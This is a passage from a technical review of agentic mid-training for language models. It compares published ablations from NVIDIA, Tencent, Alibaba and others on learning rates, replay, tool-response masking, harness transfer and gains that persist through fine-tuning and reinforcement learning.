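The content of the tool responses is a more likely explanation. Peng and colleagues cleaned up the responses and removed formatting noise from the harnesses before training. NVIDIA's trajectories come from more than ten harnesses, and its paper describes the tool responses as full of file dumps, test logs and error traces. Leaving out half the responses, as Code World Model's developers did, would also reduce the time spent training on repetitive text.

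NVIDIA's fine-tuning may also have widened the gap. The masking test used an early version of its SFT recipe. With a later version, a masked model mid-trained for the same 100 billion tokens scored 57.9% after a short SFT run, 20 points higher than in the masking test. Better SFT might have repaired much of the damage from unmasked training. Lightning also uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3-14B uses all of its 14 billion, a difference that fits NVIDIA's own explanation.

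NVIDIA's result comes from one pair of runs, but the ten-point difference is far larger than the one or two points that Singhal and colleagues attribute to chance. They also say that training on tool responses didn't work "out of the box", so it might still work with cleaner data or a different setup. On this evidence, masking is the safer choice, because it lowered Peng and colleagues' score on SWE-bench Verified only slightly, while training without it seems to have hurt NVIDIA's results a great deal.

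NVIDIA also trains on some machine output, in the form of build and system logs that make up about 1% of the mixture. The logs come in windows of 120 lines of context followed by 16 target lines, with timestamps and similar noise masked, so the model gets some practice in predicting what a machine will print next.

### Learning rate

Pre-training usually ends with a very low learning rate, which lets the model settle. A developer who then wants to teach it something new has to raise the rate again, and larger updates can overwrite what the model already knows. Singhal and colleagues measured this by mid-training Lightning for 100 billion tokens at three rates:

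| Learning rate | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 79.4 | 64.3 | 79.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5 | 66.3 | 78.8 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 76.7 | 61.5 | 74.3 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 76.8 | 63.3 | 61.7 |

Scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, fell by less than three points even at the higher rates. Scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by 18 points at the highest rate. A developer who checked only MMLU would therefore have missed most of the damage.

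In NVIDIA's early runs, the lowest rate preserved these abilities but gave smaller agent gains after SFT. Singhal and colleagues recommend a moderate increase, but they used the highest of the three rates for Lightning's main run of 500 billion tokens because they prioritized agentic gains. Their tests after SFT cover agent tasks rather than mathematics, so the results don't show whether the model regained its lost ability. For Super, they chose the lowest rate to protect its general skills.

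A developer who plans mid-training from the start can avoid the jump in learning rate. For both GLM-4.5 and Code World Model, the learning rate falls along one smooth curve through pre-training and mid-training. Code World Model's rate is still about a third of its peak when mid-training begins, so the model is still changing quickly when training on the agent data starts. Teams that start from someone else's finished base model don't have this option.

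| Model | Learning rate in mid-training | Earlier or general data in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵, then stays constant | 20% replay |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Rises to 1 × 10⁻⁵, then stays constant | 20% replay |
| Code World Model | Continues to fall, ending at 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 30% replay |
| GLM-4.5 | Continues to fall, ending at 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Long documents from pre-training, share not given |
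| daVinci-Dev | Rises to 8 × 10⁻⁵, then falls | None listed |
| TrajLong | Rises to 4 × 10⁻⁵, then falls | 75% general text, code and mathematics |

These rates are only roughly comparable because the models differ in size and batch size, and GLM-4.5 uses a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss).

### Replay

Replay mixes earlier pre-training data into the new stage so that the model retains its existing abilities. NVIDIA takes its replay data from the last phase of pre-training. With 20% replay, Nemotron 3.5 Super's average scores in knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense all stayed within 1.2 points of their starting values after 65 billion tokens. The mathematics average rose from 86.4 to 87.0. Singhal and colleagues also tried 40% replay and saw no clear benefit.

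This doesn't establish that replay protected the model. Super was trained at the lowest learning rate, which had done little harm to Lightning, and there was no run without replay for comparison. Lightning lost 18 points in mathematics despite replay. In these experiments, the learning rate seems to have mattered more than replay.

*CWM* calls replay "essential" for maintaining performance on standard tests but doesn't publish the comparison behind this claim. Replay continued in SFT, where about 30% of the data came from mid-training.

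The daVinci-Dev models are a counterexample. Their listed mid-training data includes no replay, and their learning rate peaked higher than any NVIDIA tested. Yet after 46.4 billion tokens of Python pull requests and agent trajectories, the 72-billion-parameter model's score rose from 43.3 to 44.9 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from 64.3 to 76.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The developers didn't report a test like MATH-500, where Lightning's losses were concentrated, so a similar decline could have gone unnoticed.

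## How much the stage improves agents after fine-tuning

A high score on an agent benchmark is weak evidence about mid-training, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also teaches a model to use tools. To measure what the stage adds, developers have to take one base model, give the stage to one copy and withhold it from another, then fine-tune both copies on the same data. With B for the base model, M for mid-training and S for SFT:

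$$\text{gain}=\text{score}(S(M(B)))-\text{score}(S(B))$$

NVIDIA has published a comparison of fine-tuned coding agents with and without the stage, and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab has published one for search agents. Tencent has published a similar comparison for a small general model, though its post-training also includes reinforcement learning (RL). The stage raised scores by a few points on most benchmarks, but on some it made no difference or lowered them slightly.

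### Coding agents with and without the stage

Singhal and colleagues mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 100 billion tokens, once with their full mixture and once without the agent trajectories. They then applied the same SFT to both models and the original base model, in a short version of 33 billion tokens and a full version of 100 billion. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in a range of programming languages.

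| SFT | Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | 57.1 | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Short | No trajectories | 56.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| Short | Full mixture | 57.9 | 56.8 | 20.1 |
| Full | None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Full | No trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Full | Full mixture | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

After full SFT, the full mixture added 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 19 of its 500 tasks. The software text accounted for 0.8 points and the trajectories for the other 3.0, although the trajectories made up only about a tenth of the tokens. The 3.0-point gain is more informative because both mid-trained models saw 100 billion tokens, so extra training can't explain the difference.

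Each row comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be chance, so the 0.8-point difference could be too. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks and is even noisier, which may be why the model mid-trained without trajectories did worse there than the model with no mid-training.

Short SFT is meant as a quick check on what full SFT will show, but in this experiment it was only a rough guide to the value of the full mixture. On SWE-bench Verified, the mixture's gain was 0.8 points after short SFT and 3.8 after full SFT. On Multilingual, the gain fell from 8.2 points to 3.7. On Terminal-Bench, a loss of 2.0 points after short SFT became a gain of 2.2 after full SFT.

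All the SWE-bench scores in that table come from one harness, OpenHands, and the benefit was larger in the five others that the team tried. These are Lightning's scores on SWE-bench Verified after full SFT:

| Harness | No mid-training | No trajectories | Full mixture | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 | 3.8 |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 | 11.1 |
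| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 | 14.2 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 14.9 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 | 19.0 |

Without mid-training, Lightning lost up to 17.6 points when it moved from OpenHands to another harness. With the full mixture, it lost less than four points in every harness except Hermes. Training on trajectories from each harness doesn't fully explain this, because Lightning's scores rose a lot in both Codex and Claude Code, although Codex supplied 19% of the trajectories in an early version of the set and Claude Code only 1.3%. The mixture always contained trajectories from many harnesses, so it is unclear from this experiment whether trajectories from only one would have worked as well.

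The stage improved Lightning more than the OpenHands figure alone suggests. The average gain of 11.6 points across the six harnesses may be more relevant for an open-weight model, since people will run it in software they choose themselves.

Singhal and colleagues repeated the comparison on Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has four times as many parameters, using 280 billion tokens of mid-training. They added DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch.

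| Benchmark | Short SFT only | Mid-training, short SFT | Full SFT only | Mid-training, full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 6.4 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.9 | 67.4 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.1 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| BrowseComp (subset) | 64.2 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 64.8 |

The clearest gain was on DeepSWE, the hardest of these tests. After full SFT, scores fell on SWE-bench Pro and on Multilingual, where Lightning had improved most. The researchers don't regard these declines as a consistent effect, because neither appeared after short SFT.

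The 2.1-point loss on SWE-bench Pro may be more than noise. The team estimates that scores normally vary between runs by about one point on Pro and two on DeepSWE, so the loss on Pro is as large relative to the noise as the 4.0-point gain on DeepSWE. A version mid-trained on only 65 billion tokens also did worse on Pro after full SFT, scoring 52.4. The DeepSWE gain is still better supported than the Pro loss because it appears with both amounts of mid-training and both lengths of SFT.

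### A small general model and a search agent

*Youtu-LLM* (Lu, Qin, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tencent model with about 2 billion parameters. Its last stage before post-training uses 340 billion tokens, about 60% of them trajectories. The team made 200 billion tokens of trajectories, a term it uses broadly. Of these, 45 billion are general reasoning or mathematics that language models arranged into steps such as planning, action and reflection, with no response from an outside tool. Another 70 billion are code, and 60 billion are web research.

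Lu and colleagues put versions with and without this stage through matched post-training:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Without the stage | With the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| EnConda-Bench | Setting up programming environments | 19.8 | 21.5 |
| GAIA | General research tasks | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| xbench | Web research | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| tau2-bench | Customer service | 12.5 | 15.0 |
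| BFCL V3 | Function calls | 59.3 | 58.0 |

The average gain is about two points. Lu and colleagues report it as a relative improvement of 14.4%, but nearly half of that comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the starting score was low. Scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) fell slightly, which shows that mid-training on tool-use data doesn't necessarily improve every test of tool use.

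Because the post-training included RL, these figures don't isolate the gain after SFT. In a smaller test, the team fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on 5 billion tokens, mostly ordinary assistant examples, and reported that agentic mid-training improved results by over 6% on SWE-bench Verified and 4% on GAIA. So the benefit doesn't seem to depend on RL.

The study also illustrates why comparing finished models is a misleading way to measure the stage's effect. Youtu-LLM solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 5.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Without its agentic stage, Youtu-LLM would still have solved more than twice as many tasks as the Qwen3 model, and over half of its lead came from something other than that stage.

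For search agents, Su and colleagues fine-tuned the plain Qwen3-30B-A3B base and their AgentFounder base on each of three SFT sets. Set A has a round of general conversation followed by a round of agent trajectories, set B mixes the two in both rounds, and set C uses trajectories with summarised reasoning. Each cell shows the plain base's score first and AgentFounder's second.

| SFT data | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
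|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 26.9 → 31.4 | 29.8 → 35.6 | 67.0 → 72.8 | 23.5 → 30.4 |
| Set B | 28.6 → 39.9 | 35.6 → 43.3 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
| Set C | 24.5 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 44.3 | 68.9 → 71.8 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

AgentFounder scores higher in all twelve comparisons, by about six points on average. This consistency is better evidence than any single result. On GAIA, the 1.0-point gain with set B amounts to one question. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, two of the team's near-identical runs differed by 5.8 points, as much as the gain with set A.

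How much the stage adds depends on the SFT that follows. On BrowseComp, it added 4.5 points with SFT set A and 14.3 with set C. Su and colleagues conclude that tasks that involve searching for information benefit more than tasks that need a lot of knowledge, such as Humanity's Last Exam. Their table supports this for sets B and C, but with set A, scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved the most.

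AgentFounder also fitted the SFT data more easily. Its final training loss was 0.795, against 0.866 for the plain base model, so the typical probability it gave to a token in the data was about 45% rather than 42%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that mid-training makes SFT easier. It could equally mean that the mid-training text resembled the SFT text, since a model predicts familiar material better whether or not it has become a better agent.

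In all three studies, the stage raised pass@k as well as pass@1. Youtu-LLM's lead on SWE-bench Verified grew from 5.3 points with one attempt to 7.2 with eight. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training, Lightning's pass@k was 2.3 to 4.7 points higher on four benchmarks. Singhal and colleagues infer that the stage expanded the range of problems the model can solve, as well as making it more reliable.

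The SWE-bench tests gave agents only three attempts per task, so a higher chance of at least one success is weak evidence that training added new abilities. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. If training raises its success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 49%, even though the agent could already solve the task. Separating new abilities from better reliability would take many more attempts per task.

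### How the gain grows with more training

Lu and colleagues and Su and colleagues both describe a logarithmic trend, in which the score rises by about the same amount each time the number of mid-training tokens doubles:

$$\text{score}\approx a+b\,\log_2(\text{tokens})$$

AgentFounder's average pass@3 over several benchmarks, measured after SFT, rose from 54.2% with no mid-training to 62.2% after 315 billion tokens of mid-training. The first 15 billion tokens, under 5% of the total, accounted for 3.8 of those 8.0 points. After that, each doubling of the tokens added a little less than one point, so by the end another point would have required more than 300 billion more tokens. Some of the later gain came from switching to longer sequences, which added 1.8 points between 50 and 65 billion tokens and 1.0 between 210 and 315 billion.

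Other results in the same study fit this curve poorly. After SFT on set A, the finished AgentFounder base scored 31.4% on BrowseComp, 35.6% on the Chinese version and 72.8% on GAIA. A version mid-trained with the same two-stage method on only 50 billion tokens scored 35.5%, 37.2% and 72.8% after SFT on the same set. Six times as much data brought no improvement in pass@1 on these tests. The curve uses pass@3 and more benchmarks, so it may still be right on average, but its later part deserves less confidence than its smooth shape suggests.

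The Youtu-LLM trend is for the model before fine-tuning. Its average score on APTBench, a set of questions about agent tasks, rose by more than six points over 340 billion tokens. Much of the rise came in the first 34 billion tokens. *Youtu-LLM* describes these as about 20% of the total, but they are 10%.

Singhal and colleagues measured the trend on Lightning, running full SFT before each measurement. This run started from a version of the base model that could already handle long contexts, so its starting scores differ slightly from the earlier ones.

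| Mid-training tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100B | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 200B | 64.3 | 59.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| 300B | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| 500B | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

On SWE-bench Verified, 3.4 of the 3.8 points gained came from the first 100 billion tokens, a fifth of the training. The Multilingual score kept improving until the end. A developer who cares mainly about fixing Python code could apparently have stopped after those first 100 billion tokens.

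Training repeatedly on the same trajectories can make a model worse. Lu and colleagues trained on a set of mathematical trajectories one to five times, alongside a fixed amount of general text. Scores on APTBench's mathematics questions rose up to three repetitions, but at five the model was worse at carrying out steps and judging solutions. Training on general tool-use trajectories more than once lowered the scores for coding and tool use. These tests used small datasets, and the results might differ with a larger supply of new trajectories.

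### Kimi-Dev and daVinci-Dev

*daVinci-Dev* reports that its mid-trained coding agents score 56.1% on SWE-bench Verified with 32 billion parameters and 58.5% with 72 billion. Its main comparison is with Kimi-Dev, an earlier coding model that was also mid-trained. With the same base model and harness, daVinci-Dev scored higher than Kimi-Dev after both kinds of post-training the team tried, and it used 73.1 billion tokens of mid-training, compared with roughly 150 billion for Kimi-Dev.

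This shows that one recipe for the stage can beat another while using half the data. It doesn't measure how much the stage itself adds, and the scores of 56.1% and 58.5% include the effects of post-training. The larger model's 47.1% before any SFT doesn't show how well the plain base model would have scored after the same SFT.

Kimi-Dev's developers examined how much SFT a model needs. According to Singhal and colleagues, they mid-trained the model on code changes, sequences of commits and synthetic agent interactions, after which it needed far fewer SFT tokens than the plain base to reach the same performance as an agent. That reduction could matter more than a higher final score to a developer with few good demonstrations.

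### Scoring a model before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every candidate takes a lot of compute. Even NVIDIA's short SFT uses a third as many tokens as a 100-billion-token mid-training run. Developers would like to judge a base model directly, but it often can't complete an agent task because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions or to stop at the right point. They use three main kinds of substitute measure instead.

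APTBench, from the same Tencent research group as Youtu-LLM, turns agent work into questions with short answers. Each prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a problem, with part of a trajectory if needed. The model may have to pick the right next plan from several options, write the next shell command, supply the arguments for a tool, or judge whether a solution is correct. The coding part has 3,727 questions on setting up programming environments and fixing reported bugs.

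Training on trajectories raised some of these scores sharply. On the questions about setting up environments, an earlier version of Youtu-LLM averaged 20.4%. Adding code trajectories raised its average to 39.3%, and adding the other kinds raised it to 42.0%. But on questions about locating a fault and choosing the right fix or test, all the models Lu and colleagues compared scored between 24% and 29%, which is little better than guessing if those questions have four options. The training seems to have improved the models' grasp of procedure more than their ability to find and repair faults.

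A second approach is to measure how well the model predicts trajectories that it hasn't seen. The usual unit is bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently:

$$\text{BPB}=-\frac{1}{\text{bytes}}\sum_i\log_2 P_\theta(\text{token}_i\mid\text{earlier tokens})$$

A lower value means that the model finds the recorded text more likely. Mid-training on 500 billion tokens lowered Lightning's value on the agent's decisive turns in DeepSWE trajectories from 0.171 to 0.140 bits per byte. Over 1,000 bytes of such text, the difference is 31 bits, so the mid-trained model assigns the passage a probability about two billion times higher. Singhal and colleagues exclude the formatting of tool calls from this calculation because a model can lower its score a lot just by learning where the tags go, and this effect would otherwise dominate the result.

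LoCoDiff, the third measure, tests whether a model can reproduce the final version of a file from its complete edit history. Lightning's base model reproduced none of the 198 files exactly. The share rose to 21.5% after 100 billion tokens of mid-training and to 26.8% after 500 billion.

Most of that improvement came from training on NVIDIA's commit histories, which amounted to practice on nearly the same task. Lightning reached 29.8% after only 10 billion tokens of a mixture that was half edits and histories, compared with 1.3% after the same amount of training without such data. Because the score depends so heavily on a small and particular kind of text, it is a poor guide to overall ability as an agent.

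*IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026), a report on an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters, describes measuring bits per byte on held-out agent trajectories during pre-training and mid-training. The developers also divide long agent tasks into separate abilities and test each one, which helps them find weaknesses, choose data and plan the order of training.

At NVIDIA, Singhal and colleagues measured LoCoDiff, bits per byte on repositories and trajectories, and RepoBench, which tests code completion across several files. All of these improved with mid-training, but they didn't correlate closely enough with results after SFT for the team to base recipe decisions on them. The published tables include only cases where the measures and the final results rose together, so readers can't see how large the disagreements were.

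The two positions are compatible. *IQuest-Q1*'s developers present their measures as a complement to full agent tests. Such measures may well show that a model is bad at reading error messages, for example, without predicting which of two data mixtures will produce the better agent. SFT can teach both models the missing skill, or the measure may favor models that resemble the teacher that wrote the held-out trajectories. The measures also test how well a model predicts another agent's next step, while a working agent has to deal with the results of its own steps.

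Lu and colleagues make the stronger claim that improvement on APTBench carries over to finished agents. They point out that the stage raised APTBench scores by 13.7% and scores on the six agent benchmarks by an average of 14.4%. These figures are probably close by coincidence, since changes on the individual benchmarks ranged from a 2.2% fall to a 42.7% rise.

In their results, APTBench also ranked two models in the wrong order. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model beat Youtu-LLM's base model in all four parts of APTBench, by 1.6 to 4.0 points, but after post-training Youtu-LLM was ahead on five of the six agent benchmarks. The two models had different post-training, so this isn't a fair test of APTBench as a guide to one developer's own experiments, but it does mean that a base model's score can't replace a comparison after SFT.

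### Other explanations for the gain

In each study's main comparison, the model with agentic mid-training trained on more tokens than the model without it. Su and colleagues, for example, compare AgentFounder with a base model that went straight to SFT. A stricter test would train the model without mid-training on an equal number of extra tokens, either general text or more SFT data. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this test, reasoning that mid-training complements SFT rather than replacing it.

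Lu and colleagues came closer in a small experiment that compared one version trained on general text alone with others trained on 40 billion tokens of general text and 3.3 billion tokens of mathematical trajectories. They report that the trajectories helped, but they measured this with APTBench, before fine-tuning. Their main comparison may also be skewed by the learning rate, which falls to almost zero during Youtu-LLM's agentic stage. A final fall of this kind often improves a model whatever the data, so if the version without the stage stopped earlier, it missed that benefit too.

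Additional general text probably doesn't explain most of the gains. For AgentFounder, the stage added less than 1% to the tokens its base model had already seen. In NVIDIA's run without trajectories, 100 billion extra tokens of software text changed the SWE-bench Verified score by only 0.8 points.

Longer SFT is a more serious alternative to mid-training, and NVIDIA's tables allow a rough comparison. Lightning solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks after 100 billion tokens of mid-training and short SFT. With full SFT and no mid-training, it solved 59.7% using fewer tokens in total. On Multilingual, the mid-trained version scored higher, 56.8% against 55.9%. The larger model scored 12.4% on DeepSWE after 280 billion tokens of mid-training and short SFT, and 11.7% after full SFT alone. On these tests, an extra 67 billion tokens of SFT helped about as much as a far longer mid-training stage.

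Mid-training improved the model even after full SFT. Singhal and colleagues describe full SFT as close to saturation, so more passes over the same data would probably not have closed the gap, though new SFT data might have. The SFT set contains about 430,000 trajectories, which would need to average more than 230,000 tokens each to fill 100 billion tokens without repetition. The model therefore probably saw the same examples several times during SFT, whereas mid-training gave it about 10 billion tokens of trajectories that were not in the SFT set. A fair test would add those trajectories to the SFT data of the model that skipped mid-training. If the mid-trained model still did better, the timing of the agent data would matter; if not, the extra demonstrations would be enough to explain the gain.

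The quality of the teacher models raises a similar difficulty. GLM-5.2, a later model in Zhipu's series, generated most of NVIDIA's SFT trajectories, and both copies learned from it equally. Only the mid-trained copy also learned from the teachers behind the mid-training trajectories. Some of its advantage could be skill learned from those teachers, which SFT might have passed on just as well. The same doubt applies to the comparison between daVinci-Dev and Kimi-Dev. They use the same base model and harness, but GLM-4.6, which generated daVinci-Dev's trajectories, may have been a better teacher than the source of Kimi-Dev's.

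Benchmark overlap can also distort the comparison. If answers leaked into pre-training or SFT, both copies would benefit and much of the effect would cancel out. A leak in the mid-training data would help only the mid-trained copy and look like a gain from the stage. NVIDIA filtered its data against SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and *daVinci-Dev* removed every pull request from the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. The gain on DeepSWE is also reassuring because its makers wrote the tasks themselves and the solutions weren't already on GitHub.

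Filtering doesn't remove training data that merely resembles the test. *daVinci-Dev* chose part of its data to match benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified, keeping only changes that touched one to five Python files. NVIDIA took its file histories from repositories that match the mix of languages in SWE-bench Multilingual, the benchmark where Lightning gained most. The matching probably wasn't the main reason for that gain, since Lightning improved by only 1.2 points on the benchmark without trajectories, and the larger model, with the same mixture, didn't improve after full SFT. Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's is a legitimate way to build a better coding agent, but it makes the score a less reliable guide to other kinds of work.

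None of these studies measured how much the agent trajectories in GLM-4.5's mid-training contributed to its scores, and Zhipu's report on the model doesn't compare results with and without them. Lightning, Youtu-LLM and AgentFounder make it plausible that the trajectories helped, but all three are much smaller than GLM-4.5 and had different SFT, and NVIDIA's results changed noticeably between two models trained on the same mixture.

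## Which behaviours survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The claim that agentic mid-training fixes how a model behaves can mean that the behaviour is present in the base model, that it still differs after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or that it still differs after reinforcement learning (RL). Each version needs its own comparison. Let b be how often a model shows some behaviour, such as rerunning the tests after an edit. B, M and S again stand for the base model, mid-training and SFT, and R stands for RL:

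$$\text{in the base model:}\quad b(M(B))\ \text{against}\ b(B)$$

$$\text{after SFT:}\quad b(S(M(B)))\ \text{against}\ b(S(B))$$

$$\text{after RL:}\quad b(R(S(M(B))))\ \text{against}\ b(R(S(B)))$$

S and R have to be the same on both sides of a comparison. A difference can appear in one comparison and vanish or even change sign in the next.

Differences from mid-training are easiest to find in the base model. Mid-trained base models predict unseen trajectories better, and the larger daVinci-Dev model could fix nearly half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks before any SFT. Any difference that remains after SFT has persisted through further imitation training, which can involve more agent text than mid-training did. NVIDIA's full SFT run for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used 100 billion tokens, while the mid-training run before it included about 10 billion tokens of trajectories.

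### Tool formats after SFT

The best evidence of a difference that lasts through SFT is the harness test by Singhal and colleagues, in which mid-training raised Lightning's average score across six harnesses by 11.6 points. The average was 48.1% without mid-training, 49.9% after mid-training without trajectories, and 59.8% after mid-training on the full mixture, so the trajectories account for about ten of the 11.6 points.

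The larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, shows the same pattern after 65 billion tokens of mid-training and a short supervised fine-tuning run. Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrects 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, no mid-training | With mid-training | Terminal-Bench 2.1, no mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 71.3 | 71.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
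| Pi | 57.4 | 67.8 | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| OpenCode | 54.4 | 65.8 | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Hermes | 59.8 | 63.2 | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Codex | 48.4 | 61.8 | 27.0 | 39.7 |
| Claude Code | 53.8 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 43.5 |

Mid-training raised Super's score on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 8.6 points in five harnesses but made almost no difference in the sixth, OpenHands. Much of the gain probably comes from Super being able to work with different tools and instructions, because a general improvement in programming skill should have helped in OpenHands too.

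The harnesses differ in ways that could cause a model's tool calls to fail. In an early version of NVIDIA's trajectory set, agents ran shell commands through tools named bash, execute_bash, exec_command and shell, and some harnesses had a separate tool for editing files. A model that writes one of these names by habit, instead of reading the definitions in the system prompt, will fail where the tool has another name. Mid-training may have strengthened the habit of reading the definitions. Singhal and colleagues don't report how many calls in each harness were malformed or used the wrong name, so this explanation is untested.

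Mid-training improved Super in every harness but didn't make it much less sensitive to the choice of harness. Excluding OpenHands, the gap between its best and worst harness on SWE-bench Verified fell from 11.4 points to 9.8. On Terminal-Bench, the gap grew from 17.2 points to 18.7.

As with Lightning, the results can't show whether variety in the training harnesses caused the improvement. Singhal and colleagues cite the Qwen3-Coder-Next report's finding that trajectories from a single harness transfer poorly. The SFT data also came from several harnesses, so even the models without mid-training had some variety in their training.

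### Context use after SFT

Mid-training also changed how often Lightning ran out of room. An attempt counts as a failure if the agent fills its context window of 256,000 tokens before finishing. These are the numbers of such failures after identical full SFT:

| Benchmark | Attempts | No mid-training | After 500B tokens of mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,500 | 40 (2.7%) | 26 (1.7%) |
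| SWE-bench Multilingual | 900 | 25 (2.8%) | 14 (1.6%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2,193 | 91 (4.1%) | 13 (0.6%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 712 | 8 (1.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent also hit the 200-turn limit 11 times without mid-training and once with it. Singhal and colleagues infer that mid-training makes the agent more efficient as well as more accurate. Both versions started from the same base model, which could already handle long contexts.

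Mid-training prevented 78 of these failures on SWE-bench Pro, a large drop that explains only part of the higher score. If the agent solved those tasks at its average rate of about 35%, they would account for 1.3 points of the 3.5-point gain. The true contribution is probably smaller, because the longest attempts tend to be on the hardest tasks.

The counts cover only the most extreme attempts, so they don't show whether a typical attempt became shorter. They also don't show what the agent did differently. It might have spent less time rereading files, or it might have given up sooner on hopeless tasks. Less rereading is plausible because NVIDIA removed repetitive file-inspection loops from its mid-training trajectories.

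### MidTool's comparison after RL

*MidTool*, from researchers at Snowflake and two American universities, follows the same models through mid-training, SFT and RL. The mid-training corpus has 20.3 billion tokens. Of these, 91% come from filtered web pages, PDFs and code, and from exercises and trajectories that a model wrote based on them. The other 9% come from trajectories built directly around tools.

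The researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, each with and without prior mid-training on 100,000 tool-use examples, then ran 64 steps of RL in 526 synthetic environments. They tested the resulting models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), tau2-bench and MCP-Universe, which uses real MCP servers for tasks such as financial analysis and browser control. Each cell gives the score without mid-training, then with it.

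| Benchmark and model | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Lead after SFT | Lead after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 4B | 39.7 → 50.3 | 39.5 → 54.2 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| BFCL, 8B | 47.6 → 51.1 | 45.8 → 55.1 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| tau2-bench, 4B | 8.5 → 12.2 | 13.0 → 20.0 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| tau2-bench, 8B | 10.4 → 14.8 | 17.6 → 21.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 13.2 → 18.7 | 14.5 → 23.8 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| MCP-Universe, 8B | 15.2 → 17.8 | 15.7 → 25.2 | 2.6 | 9.5 |

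The mid-trained models kept their advantage after RL, which widened it in five of the six comparisons. This is stronger evidence than the Youtu-LLM comparison, where both versions had also gone through RL but the published scores don't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT.

During RL, the mid-trained models began with higher rewards and improved faster, but the others had nearly caught up by the later steps. Both versions learned to do well in the 526 training environments, but the difference from mid-training remained visible on other tasks. The developers conclude that similar rewards in the training environments don't imply similar ability elsewhere.

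Some gains from mid-training survived RL, but they were uneven across kinds of tool use. On MCP-Universe, the published percentages imply that the 4-billion-parameter model passed 18 of 179 tasks after mid-training, SFT and RL, against four without mid-training. Thirteen of those 14 extra tasks were in financial analysis. Both models scored zero on web search whatever their training. On tau2-bench, the smaller model's score after RL was higher with mid-training than without it in retail (33.6% against 18.2%) but lower in airline (20.0% against 31.0%).

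The study includes a control that NVIDIA's lacks. The researchers mid-trained the smaller model on 20 billion tokens from Dolmino, a general mid-training mixture, and gave it the same SFT. This version scored 43.1% on BFCL, so general extra training could explain 3.4 of the 10.5 points gained on that benchmark. It did worse than the model with no mid-training on tau2-bench and MCP-Universe. The researchers didn't apply RL to the Dolmino version in this comparison. The control also doesn't rule out the influence of the teacher models, because GPT-5 and its successors generated some of MidTool's trajectories.

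What survived SFT can't have been familiarity with special marker tokens. The developers wrote the mid-training trajectories in a plain chat format without them.

### NVIDIA's short RL run

Singhal and colleagues ran a smaller check on Lightning. They compared the original model with a version mid-trained on 100 billion tokens. Both went through full SFT, then the same 20 steps of RL on tasks that software could score. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in one attempt.

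| Model | After SFT | 10 RL steps | 15 RL steps | 20 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Mid-trained | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 63.0 |

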